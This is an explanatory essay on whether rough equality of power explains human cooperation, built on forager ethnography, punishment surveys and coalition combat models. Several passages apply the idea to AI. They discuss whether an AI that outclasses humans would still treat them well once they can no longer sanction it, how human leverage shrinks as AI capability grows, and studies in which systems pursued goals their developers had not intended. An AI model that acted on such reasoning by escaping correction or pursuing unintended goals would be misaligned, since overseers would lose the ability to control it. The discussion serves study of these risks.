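# Rough equality of power as a precondition for evolved human cooperation

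## The claim, and what is meant by equal power

Rough equality of power is one proposed explanation of why humans cooperate so widely and mostly tolerate neighbours who are not their kin. The proposal starts from the puzzle of why open dominance seems to have declined in the human line. Chimpanzees and gorillas live under dominant males who get their way by force or the threat of it. Many human foragers (people who live by hunting and gathering) move camp several times a year and live with little open dominance. Their leaders can persuade but not command, hunters share their meat, and a man who tries to order others about faces ridicule or worse. *Whither dominance* (Altschul 2024) describes rank-based groups in every living African ape, so the common ancestor of humans, chimpanzees and gorillas probably had ranks too.

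In *Hierarchy in the Forest* (1999), the anthropologist Christopher Boehm gave the best-known answer. He argued that foragers never lost the urge to dominate, but that the ordinary members of a band learned to combine against anyone who acted on it. He calls this arrangement a reverse dominance hierarchy. Other researchers have extended his account, arguing that if nobody is strong enough to ignore the rest, bullying no longer benefits the bully, and over many generations people become tamer, more sensitive to blame and better at working together.

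Both halves of the contrast have exceptions. Bonobos are as closely related to humans as chimpanzees are, but they do not live under dominant males. In six bonobo communities studied by Martin Surbeck and colleagues, females outranked 70 percent of the males, and coalitions among females explain much of the difference between communities, according to National Geographic. This exception does little to weaken the account, because female bonobos are smaller than males and prevail by acting together. Ben Thomas Gleeson proposes that human egalitarian norms arose from alliances of females against dominant males.

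The human half of the claim is more doubtful. Singh and Glowacki (2022), in *Human social organization during the Late Pleistocene*, reviewed findings from 34 world regions and 27 Middle Stone Age sites and concluded that past foragers varied a great deal. Some lived in small mobile bands, while others probably lived in large settled communities, some of them with inherited rank, from at least 120,000 years ago. Even the Ju/'hoansi of the Kalahari, the usual model of an egalitarian people, seem to have had hereditary leaders before herders moved onto their land in the 1920s. The argument for the deep past is indirect, resting on evidence that people were exploiting rich coasts and that recent foragers in rich places tend to be unequal. *Toward an evolutionary ecology of (in)equality* provides evidence against it, reporting that signs of institutionalized inequality are rare in the archaeological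 record until roughly 11,000 years ago. It is no longer safe to assume that all past foragers were egalitarian, but it is still safe to assume that many bands held down their would-be chiefs and were egalitarian in the narrow sense that no adult dominated the others. Egalitarianism in this sense often applies to men more than to women, and it does not mean that everyone is equally skilled, admired or well fed.

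### Three strengths of one claim

The claim that cooperation depends on equal power may mean any of three things. The strongest version is that human cooperation could not have evolved without rough equality of power. A weaker version is that equality was one important cause among several. The third is that cooperation today, whatever produced it, lasts only while each party can still hurt the other or refuse it something.

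The middle version is the easiest to defend. *The economics of early inequality* lists seven reasons that anthropologists have given for equality among mobile foragers, and only one, the wide availability of the means of violence, concerns the power to hurt. The rest are simple tools, open access to natural resources, few possessions, little stored food, the usefulness of teamwork in hunting, and the sharing of food as insurance against bad luck. All seven tend to occur together, so it is hard to say how much each contributed to equality.

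One of the three versions can be true while another is false. Equal power may have been necessary at the start but be dispensable now, if generations of punishment left people with stable tendencies to cooperate even without it. Or cooperation might have begun with child care and shared food, owing little to equality, and still break down today whenever one party escapes everyone's control. Even if the necessity claim is true, it concerns only one lineage of apes, so it does not rule out other routes to a cooperative mind.

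For artificial intelligence, the version of the claim about the present has the gravest implications. If it is right, an AI system that treated people well while they could punish it or do without it would have no lasting reason to continue once it outclassed them. Evidence about Pleistocene bands is only indirectly relevant to that possibility. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) directly disputes the idea. It grants that a superintelligence would be acquisitive, stronger than humans and at odds with their goals, but replies that economists have found cooperation without government enforcement in a huge variety of settings. That finding is relevant but does not settle the matter, because people who trade without a state can usually still walk away, retaliate or warn others. Their cooperation shows that an outside enforcer is unnecessary, but not that cooperation would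 last if the weaker side lost these powers.

### Power, leverage, sanction and coalition

Power here means the ability to harm another party, or to withhold what it needs, whatever that party does in response. So villagers who want to burn down a landlord's barn have no power over him if his guards always catch them first. A person who feeds the camp and can stop doing so also has power, which makes this definition wider than the everyday picture of a strong man taking what he wants.

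Leverage is the power one party has over another in a particular relationship, such as a bank's power over its borrowers but not over people who owe it nothing. According to *Dominance in Humans*, by Zeng, Cheng and Henrich, subordinate primates who groom a dominant animal, share food with it or fight beside it can punish it by stopping, unless it can force them to continue. Humans can also leave for another group, and the threat of leaving softens a hierarchy even when nobody goes. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, applies the same idea to AI. Humans have leverage over an AI system if it depends on what they supply, or if they can impose losses on it that are large relative to what it can produce. By this measure, human leverage can shrink as the system becomes more productive, even if human strength stays the same.

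A sanction is any penalty that someone imposes for breaking a norm. Among foragers, sanctions range from criticism and ridicule to ostracism and killing. For AI systems, Mohseni counts any loss to a misaligned variant, meaning one whose goals give too little weight to what humans want, whether the loss comes from monitors, developers who retire the variant or customers who leave it. Retraining also counts. None of this assumes that the system minds being sanctioned. Sanctions can deter offenders who foresee them, but they can also work by removal, when offenders leave fewer descendants or copies. Over evolutionary time, removal may have mattered as much as deterrence.

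A coalition is two or more individuals acting together against a third. It may last a minute or a lifetime.

### Equal strength and equal vulnerability

"Equal power" here means that people can kill one another despite differences in strength. Thomas Hobbes described this kind of equality in *Leviathan* (1651). He conceded that some men are stronger or quicker than others but denied that this counted for much, since the weakest can still kill the strongest "either by secret machination or by confederacy with others". Secret plotting requires only an opportunity, such as when the strongest man is asleep, and confederacy requires allies.

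Equal power can mean equal strength or equal vulnerability. People are equal in strength if any of them might win a fair fight against any other. They are equally vulnerable if the rest of the group could defeat any one of them. The claim about human evolution requires only equal vulnerability, which a group can have even if its members differ enormously in strength. Gavrilets, Duenez-Guzman and Vose (2008), in *Dynamics of Alliance Formation and the Egalitarian Revolution*, simulated groups whose members had very unequal fighting ability. Once stable alliances formed, a member's success depended on the alliance's size and solidity and only weakly on personal strength. In their model, three fighters of strength 4 beat a lone fighter of strength 10 nearly four times in five. Zeng and colleagues point out that language also helps subordinates by letting them plan an attack together, and that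 projectiles and ambush make the attack easier to carry out.

Hobbes thought equality leads to war unless men have "a common power to keep them all in awe". He reasoned that if everyone can kill everyone, then everyone has an equal hope of getting what he wants, so two men who want the same thing become enemies, and the safest course is to strike first. This is a real objection to the simple claim that equal power produces peace. In Boehm's answer, the band itself is the common power, because its members agree on what counts as bullying and each can expect the others to join in against it. Without that organisation, their vulnerability to one another would produce little besides fear.

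Equal vulnerability ends when one party becomes so powerful that all the others combined cannot harm it. David Hume considered such a case when he imagined creatures too weak to make their resentment felt. No forager ever stayed that powerful for long, but an AI system might.

### Where an AI system gets its dispositions

The systems in question are mostly large language models, which are networks with billions or more adjustable numbers. Developers make them in two broad stages. In the first, pretraining, the network processes a huge amount of text, mostly written by people, and predicts each successive word fragment. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm called gradient descent adjusts the numbers to make the correct fragments slightly more probable. The resulting network can continue almost any text in almost any human manner, whether kind or cruel.

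Reinforcement learning comes next. The model attempts tasks that a computer can check, such as maths problems or programming, and writes replies that are rated by people or by other models in their place. Each attempt gets a score, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers choose the tasks and ratings with some character in mind, usually a helpful and honest one, but training reinforces whatever tendencies scored well, and these may not match that character.

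The system never has to live for years among peers who could gang up on it. Some people infer that it will lack the traits that living among such peers produced in humans. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares defend a broader form of this inference in *Human Values Are Contingent*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They suggest that human empathy arose because our ancestors used their own brains as templates for guessing what others felt. A network that starts without a humanlike brain cannot take that shortcut. They also describe friendship as a distant result of the need for allies. A companion page adds that kindness plausibly depended on life in groups whose members had a limited ability to deceive one another. That condition comes close to equal vulnerability, since it is hard to form a coalition against someone who can fool everybody.

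Pretraining complicates the inference. The training text comes from people who did live among peers who could punish them, and it is full of their promises, grudges, apologies and trials. A system that predicts this text well has to represent much of what people care about, though Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that representing these concerns leads to sharing them. Reinforcement learning is a second complication, because a low score makes the behaviour that earned it rarer, somewhat as a punishment would. But developers do the scoring, and they hold nearly all the power during training.

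In 2019 the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the computer scientist Yann LeCun drew the opposite conclusion from the same lack of evolutionary history. Their Scientific American article *Don't Fear the Terminator* argued that fear of an AI takeover confuses intelligence with the drive to dominate. They wrote that intelligence is a means of pursuing goals and does not supply them. Intelligence and dominance seem inseparable to us because we are primates, and intelligence helped individual primates gain rank. But female Asian elephants are highly intelligent and show no clear dominance hierarchies, and dominance-seeking appears to be linked more to testosterone than to intelligence. AI systems did not go through the natural selection that gave animals a survival instinct, so they lack that instinct, and their intelligence can serve whatever goals humans set. On this view, AI systems would have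 no drive to dominate, so the question of who could punish them hardly arises.

In *The Selfish Machine*, Boudry and Friederich set out two standard replies. The first, instrumental convergence, is that staying in operation and gathering resources help with almost any goal, so a system may seek both without craving rank. The second is that selection may act on AI systems after all, since developers and markets copy some variants and drop others. Boudry and Friederich are sceptical of the second as it stands, because people who choose among systems can favour docile ones, as breeders did with dogs. But they agree that systems reproducing without human supervision would be dangerous.

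The first reply is more damaging. Zador and LeCun give good reasons to think that an AI system will not inherit an ape's appetite for status, but their conclusion also requires humans to succeed in giving it the goals they intend. LeCun later relied on that requirement openly in a 2024 interview that Mohseni cites, where he held that AI systems will remain subservient because humans set their goals. Mohseni also points to several studies in which systems acted as if they pursued goals that their developers had not intended. The two opposed inferences are compatible, because a system might lack both the human drive to dominate and the human reluctance to harm. How it treated people would then depend on what it was trying to do and who stood in the way.

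Judging the claim requires evidence about people first, because the comparison with AI depends on it. The first questions are how forager bands restrain those who would dominate them, and under what conditions a coalition of the weak defeats the strong. The next are whether long-term punishment of bullies made humans less aggressive by nature, whether ordinary decency now rests on conscience or on fear of punishment, and how people treat beings that cannot retaliate at all. The questions about AI begin with whether humans could punish systems far more capable than themselves. If they could not, it matters whether dependence could restrain the stronger partner, and what happens to human bargaining power as AI needs people less. Other questions are whether many AI systems of comparable strength would police one another, whether humans would benefit if they did, and what people can instil in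 AI systems while they still control training. The final question is which of the three versions of the claim the evidence as a whole supports.

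## How forager bands restrain would-be dominators

Anthropologists long attributed the equality of forager bands to unplanned circumstances, such as few possessions, scattered food and families that come and go too often for anyone to build a following. Boehm disputed this explanation in a 1993 article, excerpted at length in the P2P Foundation's *Egalitarian Behavior and Reverse Dominance Hierarchy*. He pointed out that many settled gardeners and herders also live without strong leaders, so nomadic life cannot be the general cause. These peoples share small local groups and an outspoken dislike of bossiness, and Boehm proposed that they deliberately act on that dislike. Others had come close to this view. Richard Lee had noticed that the Ju/'hoansi, whom he called the !Kung, worked to stop any man from rising above the rest. James Woodburn, who compared three African hunter-gatherer societies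 in 1982, had also traced their equality to people's intentions. Boehm developed the idea into a general theory, the reverse dominance hierarchy.

Boehm (2000) argues in *Conflict and the Evolution of Social Control* that people still want to dominate. He contrasts them with squirrel monkeys, which have little inborn drive to dominate or submit and so live as equals without effort. Humans have both drives, he argues, and creatures that like to dominate hate being dominated. Their resentment gives subordinates a reason to rebel, and a shared moral code lets them rebel together and keep at it. They also have an economic motive, he adds, because a bully who took most of the large game would wreck the sharing that insures families against bad luck in hunting.

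His main evidence that the urge to dominate survives is that chiefs can reappear quickly after foragers settle down. But the older explanation predicts the same thing, because settled people can store food and accumulate property. Mobile bands provide better evidence, since would-be big men keep appearing and the other members keep having to deal with them.

### From mockery to killing

Restraint usually begins with talk. In a camp of 20 to 40 people, everyone soon knows who has boasted, hidden food or started giving orders. *Norm Enforcement among the Ju/'hoansi Bushmen* (Wiessner 2005) reports that people start with jokes and mimicry, which let the offender laugh along and back down, but everyone understands that worse will follow if he doesn't. Two men in the study went on acting like big shots and faced harsh criticism over the following days. The others refused to share meat with one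 of them, and he left for a few weeks until tempers cooled. A respected leader, one of the few cattle owners in the area, was accused of the same fault and sat through long criticism in silence. He then remarked that one of his cows was behaving dangerously, slaughtered it and gave the meat away.

Harsh criticism works because the critics are unlikely to share food with the offender until their anger passes. If he is a leader, they can also stop following him. Wiessner watched one attempt to depose a village leader who had married into the group and risen through his skill at hunting, healing and mediation. As he aged, he grew selfish. His opponents wanted his position, but they talked mostly about how much tea and sugar he secretly consumed. Each time his standing was about to fall to a new low, he killed and shared a large animal or performed brilliantly for tourists. The group would evidently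 tolerate a good deal of selfishness from a man who contributed enough, and he died before his opponents could remove him.

The band can also separate itself from an offender. Families on bad terms with the rest of a camp often move away, and relations may recover once they have gone. Sometimes the others force them out. One coalition considered a family drunken, promiscuous and unruly, and drove them out by refusing to share with them. The coalition also asked Wiessner not to give the family anything.

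Forager bands kill would-be dominators as a last resort. Lee recorded the best-known case, the killing of /Twi, a Ju/'hoan man who had killed more than once. The others ambushed him in daylight and shot him with poisoned arrows until, as one of them remembered, he looked like a porcupine. After he died, the women joined the men in stabbing his body with spears. Lee interpreted this as sharing responsibility for the death, and it also left /Twi's kin with no single killer to blame. In his 1993 article, Boehm gathers similar reports from elsewhere. Some Aboriginal groups in Arnhem Land killed aggressive men who tried to dominate them. The Iliaura of central Australia handed a quarrelsome man reputed to have strong magic to a neighbouring people's vengeance party, and the Yaruro of South America killed a "chief" who made his own deals with outsiders. Boehm notes that such killings are easy where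 nobody has bodyguards or a loyal police force. They are harder among peoples who feud, because the dead man's clan may retaliate, though his own clan can kill him without starting a feud.

### How often bands kill bullies

Boehm (2014), in *The moral consequences of social selection*, reports a survey of 50 societies of mobile, economically independent hunter-gatherers. He chose only this type because he thinks it predominated in the late Pleistocene. Ethnographers had reported executions by the group in 24 of the 50. Boehm classified 45 reports of these executions by offence, and 21 concerned people who had intimidated the group. Six concerned sexual offences, five breaches of taboo that endangered everyone, one theft, and one cheating over meat. The rest were miscellaneous or unspecified. He concludes that bullying is the main capital crime among such foragers. Since the ethnographies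 cover only a century or so, he predicts that a record of ten thousand years would contain executions of bullies in every mobile forager society.

Eleven of the 21 reports concern malicious sorcery, and the people accused may not all have been bullies. A man may well use a reputation for sorcery to terrify his neighbours, but people also suspect sorcery when someone falls ill or dies without an obvious cause. Boehm was stricter in 1993, when he left out the Gebusi of New Guinea, who kill supposed sorcerers, because the anthropologist Bruce Knauft doubted that they were consciously picking out aggressive people. Without sorcery, ten reports remain, from at most ten of the fifty societies: five of repeated murder, three of other tyrannical behaviour and two of psychotic aggression.

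The survey is also prone to undercounting executions. Ethnographers often arrived after colonial governments had begun to prosecute killings, so people had good reason to keep quiet about them. Few ethnographers stayed long enough to witness an event that might happen once in a generation. Some executions may therefore have happened in societies where none were reported. The survey is good evidence that ordinary members of mobile bands could kill a tyrant and sometimes did, but it doesn't reliably show how often, which matters for the execution hypothesis because it depends on that frequency.

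### What people in the camps complained about

Punishment short of killing is much easier to observe. Wiessner took notes on 308 conversations among groups of Ju/'hoansi, about half in Botswana in 1974 and the rest in Namibia in 1996 and 1997, leaving out talk among people who were drunk. In 171 of the conversations (56 percent), somebody criticised another person for breaking a norm. Only 22 (7 percent) included praise, and people praised generosity only once. Wiessner thinks praise threatens equality because thanking a giver implies that the receiver owes something.

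Several of her findings fit Boehm's theory well. The Ju/'hoansi considered about a quarter of the adults in her sample "strong", meaning persuasive and usually good at hunting, gathering, music or healing. Strong people were criticised about twice as often as average people, and weaker people did not hesitate to criticise them to their faces. All 29 complaints about big-shot behaviour came from groups of three or more. Complaints by groups were also less likely to meet with no visible response (30 percent, against 63 percent of complaints by individuals).

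But only 12 percent of the issues that the Ju/'hoansi raised when criticizing others concerned big shots, compared with 18 percent for neglect of kin. People also criticized the weak nearly as often as the strong, mostly because they blamed a few low-status women for relationships with Bantu men. Although every camp had able adults who produced far less than others, only five complaints concerned low effort.

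The coalitions Wiessner saw among the Ju/'hoansi were looser than the large, united ones Boehm describes. Everyone present took part in only 43 of the 128 cases of group punishment. Some people held back because they disagreed or were loyal to a relative, and others to leave the offender enough support to stay in camp. The most respected landowner stayed out of 28 of the 45 cases where one was present. In all her years with the Ju/'hoansi, Wiessner never saw anyone punished for failing to punish.

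This looseness helps to keep punishers safe. She assessed 124 group cases for harm to the punishers and found it in only 11, ranging from tense relations to the loss of a camp member. Anyone could start a complaint, so the risk did not always fall on the same people, and those who feared trouble could stay out of it. Men often let women do the criticising where a quarrel between men might turn violent. Nobody was powerful enough to take revenge on the whole group. However, the offender visibly reformed or promised to in only 18 of the 124 cases.

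The system could also fail. Between 1993 and 2003, as alcohol spread and Ju/'hoan life changed rapidly, homicide increased enormously and offenders often faced few consequences. Wiessner thinks this happened because punishing had become too great a burden even for people who would once have done it. She also doubts that these informal methods would work in a larger society whose members moved less.

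### Punishment in other societies

Anthropologists have studied the Ju/'hoansi more than most peoples, but *Norm violations and punishments across human societies* (Garfield, Ringen and colleagues, 2023) covers 131 largely non-industrial societies. The researchers checked one ethnography per society for evidence of four kinds of punishment. They found evidence of physical punishment in 38 percent of the societies, material penalties such as fines in 35 percent, execution in 34 percent, and damage to reputation in 25 percent.

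The low figure for reputation is hard to reconcile with Wiessner's finding that people in the camps criticised each other in more than half of the conversations she recorded. The most likely reason is that outsiders often miss gossip, as Garfield and colleagues acknowledge. They also found more evidence of every kind of punishment in longer books, so all four percentages are probably too low.

Execution was somewhat more likely to appear in stratified societies than in egalitarian ones, while punishment through reputation went with equality. This does not contradict Boehm's claim that killing bullies is a mark of egalitarian life, because the study covered adultery, rape, cowardice in war, and offences concerning religion and food, but not bullying. It would count a king's execution of an adulterer but not a band's killing of a tyrant for his tyranny. The finding does show that execution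 in general is not a sign that the weak are in control, since rulers execute people too.

Boehm's theory also requires people to act against bullies who have not harmed them. In a newer study, *Third-party punishment is common across human societies but varies with socioecology*, Garfield, Fiorio and colleagues examine who does the punishing. Their coders read 3,961 ethnographic passages from 60 societies and distinguished victims who retaliated from third parties who punished on someone else's behalf. By their estimate, third parties punish in 94 percent of the societies and victims in 67 percent. Most third-party punishment served the community as a whole. Among the societies with third-party punishment, 39 percent had clear evidence of people punishing on behalf of relatives, and 9 percent had clear evidence of it on behalf of friends or allies.

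This finding counts against the suspicion that small societies leave justice to the victim, but it supports Boehm less than the 94 percent suggests. Punishment on behalf of the community includes punishment by courts and other institutions as well as by angry neighbours, and it was more common in societies with specialised labour and political integration. Retaliation by victims was more common in societies with less of both, such as bands. In some small societies, bystanders seem not to punish at all. Manvir Singh and Zachary Garfield examined 444 offences among the Mentawai, gardeners in Indonesia, and found that victims demanded the penalties while third parties mostly mediated. Collective punishment is therefore widespread but not universal, and the Ju/'hoansi may be unusually good at it.

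### Who counts as an equal

Boehm concedes that forager equality favours men, and his 2000 paper expressly sets aside domination within families. This leaves out a good deal, since a man whose band would never let him give orders to his neighbours might still give orders to his wife.

Ju/'hoan women took part in the coalition. They started 72 of the 138 criticisms for which Wiessner recorded the sex of both parties, and men were the targets of 110. But the group could also use the same methods against a woman. In 1974 a coalition ostracised one who had had several passing relationships with Bantu men. She left the area after harsh and repeated criticism, and later died. Wiessner attributes the hostility to the men's fear of losing possible wives to outsiders. The woman was not dominating anyone, but the majority had the power to control her and used it. Across the 131 societies that Garfield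 and colleagues compared, physical punishment was the most common response to adultery, and they connect this with men's control over their partners.

Age also mattered. Per person, unmarried young Ju/'hoan adults drew criticism more than ten times as often as the elderly and started it less often than any other group. The samples are tiny (nine young adults and twelve elderly ones), but the gap fits Wiessner's remark that the young generally defer to the old.

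All of this is consistent with the narrow claim that ordinary members can stop any one person from ruling the band. But it also shows that a coalition able to restrain a bully can enforce the wishes of men or elders, and can punish people who are not strong.

In *Egalitarianism is not equality*, Duncan Stibbard-Hawkes and Christopher von Rueden raise a related objection about motive. They argue that no society is strictly equal, and that people in the societies we call egalitarian are often defending their own autonomy or interests rather than equality as such. Wiessner's notes partly support this. The Ju/'hoansi held that no adult may command another, but they accepted that some people would own more than others even after sharing what they should. When someone complained out of jealousy over possessions, the others told them to be quiet. Boehm can accept nearly all of this, because his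 theory depends on people resisting being ruled, whether or not they value equality itself.

Mobility is a more serious alternative explanation for equality in bands. Woodburn emphasised how easily the Hadza of Tanzania and similar foragers can leave people they dislike. A bully can rule only those who stay, so a family with relatives in other camps may escape him without any coalition. If bands stayed equal mainly because people could leave, collective punishment mattered less than Boehm supposed.

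### Whether Pleistocene bands did the same

Boehm assumes in his 1999 book that humans lived as equals for thousands of generations before hierarchical societies appeared. He surveyed 50 societies of mobile foragers because he believed that our ancestors were mobile foragers. A year later he wrote that there was no evidence of settled people 100,000 or even 25,000 years ago. If Singh and Glowacki are right that some communities had already settled on rich coasts by then, Boehm's survey is evidence only about our mobile ancestors, and better ethnography cannot fix that limitation.

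In *The Dawn of Everything* (2021), David Graeber and David Wengrow welcome Boehm's idea that foragers understand politics and shape their societies on purpose, but they ask why people with that ability would have made the same choice everywhere for so long. They point to lavish Ice Age burials and to recent peoples who lived under strong authority in one season and without it in another. The burials are ambiguous, because mourners may honour someone who had no power to command. The seasonal cases are harder to dismiss, since they show people can accept a chief for part of the year and get rid of him afterwards.

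Boehm partly explains why so many people would have chosen equality. If mobile hunters everywhere depended on large game that they could not store, they all had a similar reason to stop anyone from taking control of the meat. This does not explain what people did on a coast where fish were plentiful all year. Boehm says that settled foragers often stay suspicious of authority, but that larger groups can gain from a good leader and tolerate his privileges in return. Where Pleistocene communities accepted hereditary chiefs on these terms, a domineering man could prosper and leave many children, and any selection against men like him would have weakened for as long as the arrangement lasted.

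## When a coalition of the weak can defeat the strong

Even where nobody accepted a chief, a band could restrain a domineering man only if its members were able to beat him and had a reason to try. *Models of animal coalitions and their implications for human evolution* (Ihara, 2024) summarises an influential model of male primates by Pandit and van Schaik, which treats these two requirements separately. In the model, a coalition forms if it is feasible, meaning strong enough to defeat the top-ranking male, and profitable, meaning that every member gains more than he loses by joining. Feasibility depends on how far numbers can make up for individual strength, which military theorists have analysed in some detail.

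### Lanchester's two laws

In 1916 the English engineer Frederick Lanchester described two laws of combat. In *Fight the power*, Johnson and MacKay (2015) apply them to human evolution. Suppose m fighters of ability p fight n fighters of ability q, where ability is the rate at which one fighter puts opponents out of action.

If the fight is a series of duels, only some number ℓ on each side can engage at any moment, and the rest wait their turn. The two sides then lose fighters at these rates:

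dm/dt = −qℓ and dn/dt = −pℓ

Dividing one equation by the other removes both time and ℓ and leaves dm/dn = q/p, so the ratio of losses stays the same however many people are waiting. Adding up the losses from the start, when the numbers were m₀ and n₀, gives:

p(m₀ − m) = q(n₀ − n)

The first side wins if it still has fighters when n reaches zero, which happens if pm₀ is greater than qn₀. Fighting strength is therefore ability times number, which is called the linear law.

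If everyone can attack at once, each side's losses depend on how many enemies it faces:

dm/dt = −qn and dn/dt = −pm

Dividing again gives dm/dn = qn/pm, or pm dm = qn dn, and adding up the losses now gives:

p(m₀² − m²) = q(n₀² − n²)

Under the square law, the first side wins if pm₀² is greater than qn₀². A side's strength is now its ability times the square of its number, because the larger side can concentrate several attacks on each enemy while the smaller side has to spread its efforts thinly.

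To beat an individual who is *a* times as able as each of them, a coalition needs more than *a* members if he can make them fight him one at a time, but only more than √*a* if they can all attack together. Beating someone 100 times as able takes 101 people in successive duels but 11 in a joint attack. Beating a man four times as able, which is closer to anything a forager might meet, takes five people in duels or three in a joint attack.

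Attacking together is also safer than attacking in turn. When three people fight one opponent of equal ability to the death, each attacker has a 1 in 3 chance of dying if they fight in turn, but only a 1 in 18 chance if they fight together. With k attackers to each defender, the risk is 1/k if they fight in turn (the linear law) and roughly 1/(2k²) if they fight together (the square law). But bullies are often stronger than average, which increases the risk. If the victim is four times as able as each of three attackers who fight together, each attacker has about a 1 in 4 chance of dying, and it takes six attackers to reduce that to 1 in 18.

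### How often the square law applies

Real battles seldom follow the square law. Johnson and MacKay call the evidence for it scant and report that land and air battles usually come closer to the linear law. They think this is because an outnumbered force can normally limit how many enemies reach it. In 1867 Crazy Horse led a thousand Sioux warriors against about thirty men behind a ring of wagons in Wyoming. When the warriors attacked on foot up a narrow ravine, those in front blocked the fire of those behind, and the defenders held out.

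The squared advantage therefore holds only when the larger side has clear targets, room for everyone to attack, and good enough timing to attack together. An ambush on a man alone in the open meets all these conditions, and he has nobody to guard his back, so Johnson and MacKay expect the square law to fit small raids much better than battles. This is plausible, but they write mainly about raids on other groups and have no measurements of how fights between a band and its own bully turn out. They also note that perhaps only three or four people can get at one victim with their bare hands. Eleven people could not all attack at once unless they had something to throw or a weapon with some reach.

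### Why a bystander would take the risk

Even a 1 in 18 chance of death is a big risk to take to stop a quarrel between two other people. Gavrilets (2012), in *On the evolutionary origins of the egalitarian syndrome*, asks how natural selection could favour taking such a risk. In his model, stronger members of a group try to take food from the members who find it. A third member sees each dispute and can join in on the victim's side, but he gets none of the food for doing so and may be hurt.

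A bystander can gain by helping to stop a rich man from taking a poorer man's property, even if he gets none of it himself, because natural selection depends on how well he does compared with the others. In Gavrilets's model, each member's share of the group's offspring is R^β divided by the sum of R^β for everyone, where R is what a member owns and β measures how steeply success rises with wealth. Suppose β is 2 and three men own 4, 4 and 6 units. The first man's share is 16/68, or 24 percent. If the richest man takes 2 units from the second, the first man's share falls to 16/84, or 19 percent, even though he still owns 4 units. Whenever β is above 1, a transfer from a poorer member to a richer one reduces every bystander's share.

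This benefit is small, so helping evolves only if coalitions are very efficient. In a talk with the same title, Gavrilets models a coalition's strength as the average strength of its members times their number raised to some power. Under the square law that power is 2, but helping required a power of about 3, which gives two partners eight times their average strength instead of four. Small groups and steep hierarchies also made helping more likely. Where helping evolved, bullying became much rarer but did not disappear.

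The model therefore requires a coalition to be stronger than Lanchester's square law would make it, though Gavrilets expects that several helpers would strengthen the effect. With several helpers, however, each could hang back and let another step in. The model leaves out this problem because each dispute has only one bystander.

### Sudden alliances

People may also help out of friendship, without calculating what they might lose. In the simulation by Gavrilets and colleagues, each member of a group likes or dislikes each of the others to some degree and is more likely to help those he likes. Members like each other more after winning a fight together and less after fighting on opposite sides, and all these feelings fade with time. When the researchers slightly increased the size of the group, or the chance that members would notice a fight, the group could jump from no alliances to at least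 one whose members always supported each other.

An alliance of this kind may still leave outsiders to suffer. A single alliance could absorb the whole group only if the young inherited the friendships of a parent or role model. Larger alliances then won more fights and passed their friendships on to more of the young, so within several generations everyone could belong to the same one. In some runs, though, this alliance broke up soon after taking in the last outsider because its members started to quarrel.

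Calmettes and Weiss (2017), in *The emergence of egalitarianism in a model of early human societies*, find that gossip can produce a similar jump. They simulate a band with 15 males, each with a dominance score that combines aggressiveness with resentment at being dominated and peaks at age 25. A coalition's score is the sum of its members' scores multiplied by a gossip factor, which represents how well they can talk behind the dominant male's back. In a typical run, the strongest male outranked every possible coalition until this factor reached about 0.15. Between about 0.15 and 0.35, a coalition of all 15 sometimes outranked him, and above that it always did.

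The arithmetic makes the jump less surprising. With 15 members, a gossip factor of 0.15 makes the coalition a little more than twice as strong as its average member, so it will beat any leader weaker than that. In both models the researchers assume that larger coalitions are stronger, and Gavrilets and colleagues assume the square law itself. The models make it believable that a gradual improvement in memory or speech could have changed social life quickly, but they are not evidence that it did.

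Calmettes and Weiss also tested what happens when some members shirk. They multiplied each possible coalition's score by a random number between 0 (everyone shirks) and 1 (everyone does their part). The shift to equality still came, at a gossip factor of 0.18, but the coalition that took over always had a multiplier above 0.95. So the band became equal only when, by chance, there was a coalition in which almost nobody shirked, and the model does not explain what would keep its members from shirking.

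### Why the weak often side with the strong

Someone who decides to join a fight also has to choose a side, and the stronger party may be the better ally. Ihara models three individuals, X, Y and Z, with fighting abilities x, y and z in descending order. Two of them quarrel, and the third can help either one or stay out. If Y and Z fight X together, their chance of winning is:

s(y + z) / [s(y + z) + x]

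The number s measures how well allies work together. When s is 1, a pair is as strong as its two members added up. Under the square law, s is 2 for a pair, because the pair's strength is four times its members' average ability, which is twice their sum. If X, Y and Z have abilities of 5, 4 and 3, Y and Z together beat X 58 percent of the time when s is 1 and 74 percent when s is 2.

Whether they will try it depends on how winners divide the gains. Ihara compares three rules. Under one, each winner gets the full prize, as may happen when animals fight over status. Under another, the winners split the prize equally. Y and Z never combine against X under either of these rules. An animal that helps anyone helps the stronger of the other two, because a stronger partner makes victory more likely and takes no more of the prize than a weaker one would.

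Y and Z can unite only under the remaining rule, which divides the prize in proportion to fighting ability. Even then, they need good teamwork, and losing a fight must do little harm relative to the value of winning. If k is the harm from losing divided by the value of winning, s must exceed 1 + 2k before either will back the other against X, and 1 + 3k before both will. These are minimums, and the exact thresholds depend on the three abilities. With abilities of 5, 4 and 3 and a k of 0.2, Y backs Z once s passes 1.6, and Z backs Y once it passes 1.8, so teamwork at the level of the square law would be enough. Ihara's condition is easier to meet than Gavrilets's because the helper gets part of the prize.

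Ihara's model predicts that the weak will side with the strongest man if people split their gains equally, but this assumes that he keeps to the bargain after the fight. A bully is unlikely to do that, so his potential allies have to expect him to take what his strength allows. That is much closer to the rule under which the weak unite. The wide sharing of large game among Boehm's foragers is therefore less of a problem for his account than it looks.

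Other male primates often side with the strong. Ihara tabulates 19 sets of observations from nine species. In 14 of them, males combined against a lower-ranking male more often than against a higher-ranking one. The largest set covers 1,188 coalitions among bonnet macaques, of which 594 were against an inferior and 159 against a superior. In the rest, one ally ranked above the target and the other below. The evidence on chimpanzees is mixed and very thin. Boesch and Boesch-Achermann recorded 13 coalitions, 8 of them against a superior, while Nishida and Hosaka recorded 19, only 5 of them against a superior. The ability to form coalitions isn't enough to produce equality, since the animals at the top can use it to stay there.

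### Weapons or language

Many researchers think weapons made coalitions against the strongest more effective in humans. In *Targeted conspiratorial killing, human self-domestication and the evolution of groupishness*, Wrangham (2021) recounts how Woodburn pointed out that men armed for hunting can easily kill others in their group, and how Bingham and others went on to argue that weapons transformed human social life. In Lanchester's terms, a spear makes differences in muscle matter less, and weapons that work at a distance let more people attack at once.

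Harvey (2014), in *Early Humans' Egalitarian Politics*, argues that weapons made people equal before coalitions did. He thinks a coalition that forms inside a hierarchy will be hierarchical too, so overthrowing one master only installs another. On his account, clubs and stones changed this by letting any individual deter any other. He quotes a saying that Richard Lee heard when arguments between Bushmen came close to a fight: "we are all men and we can fight: I'm going to get my arrows".

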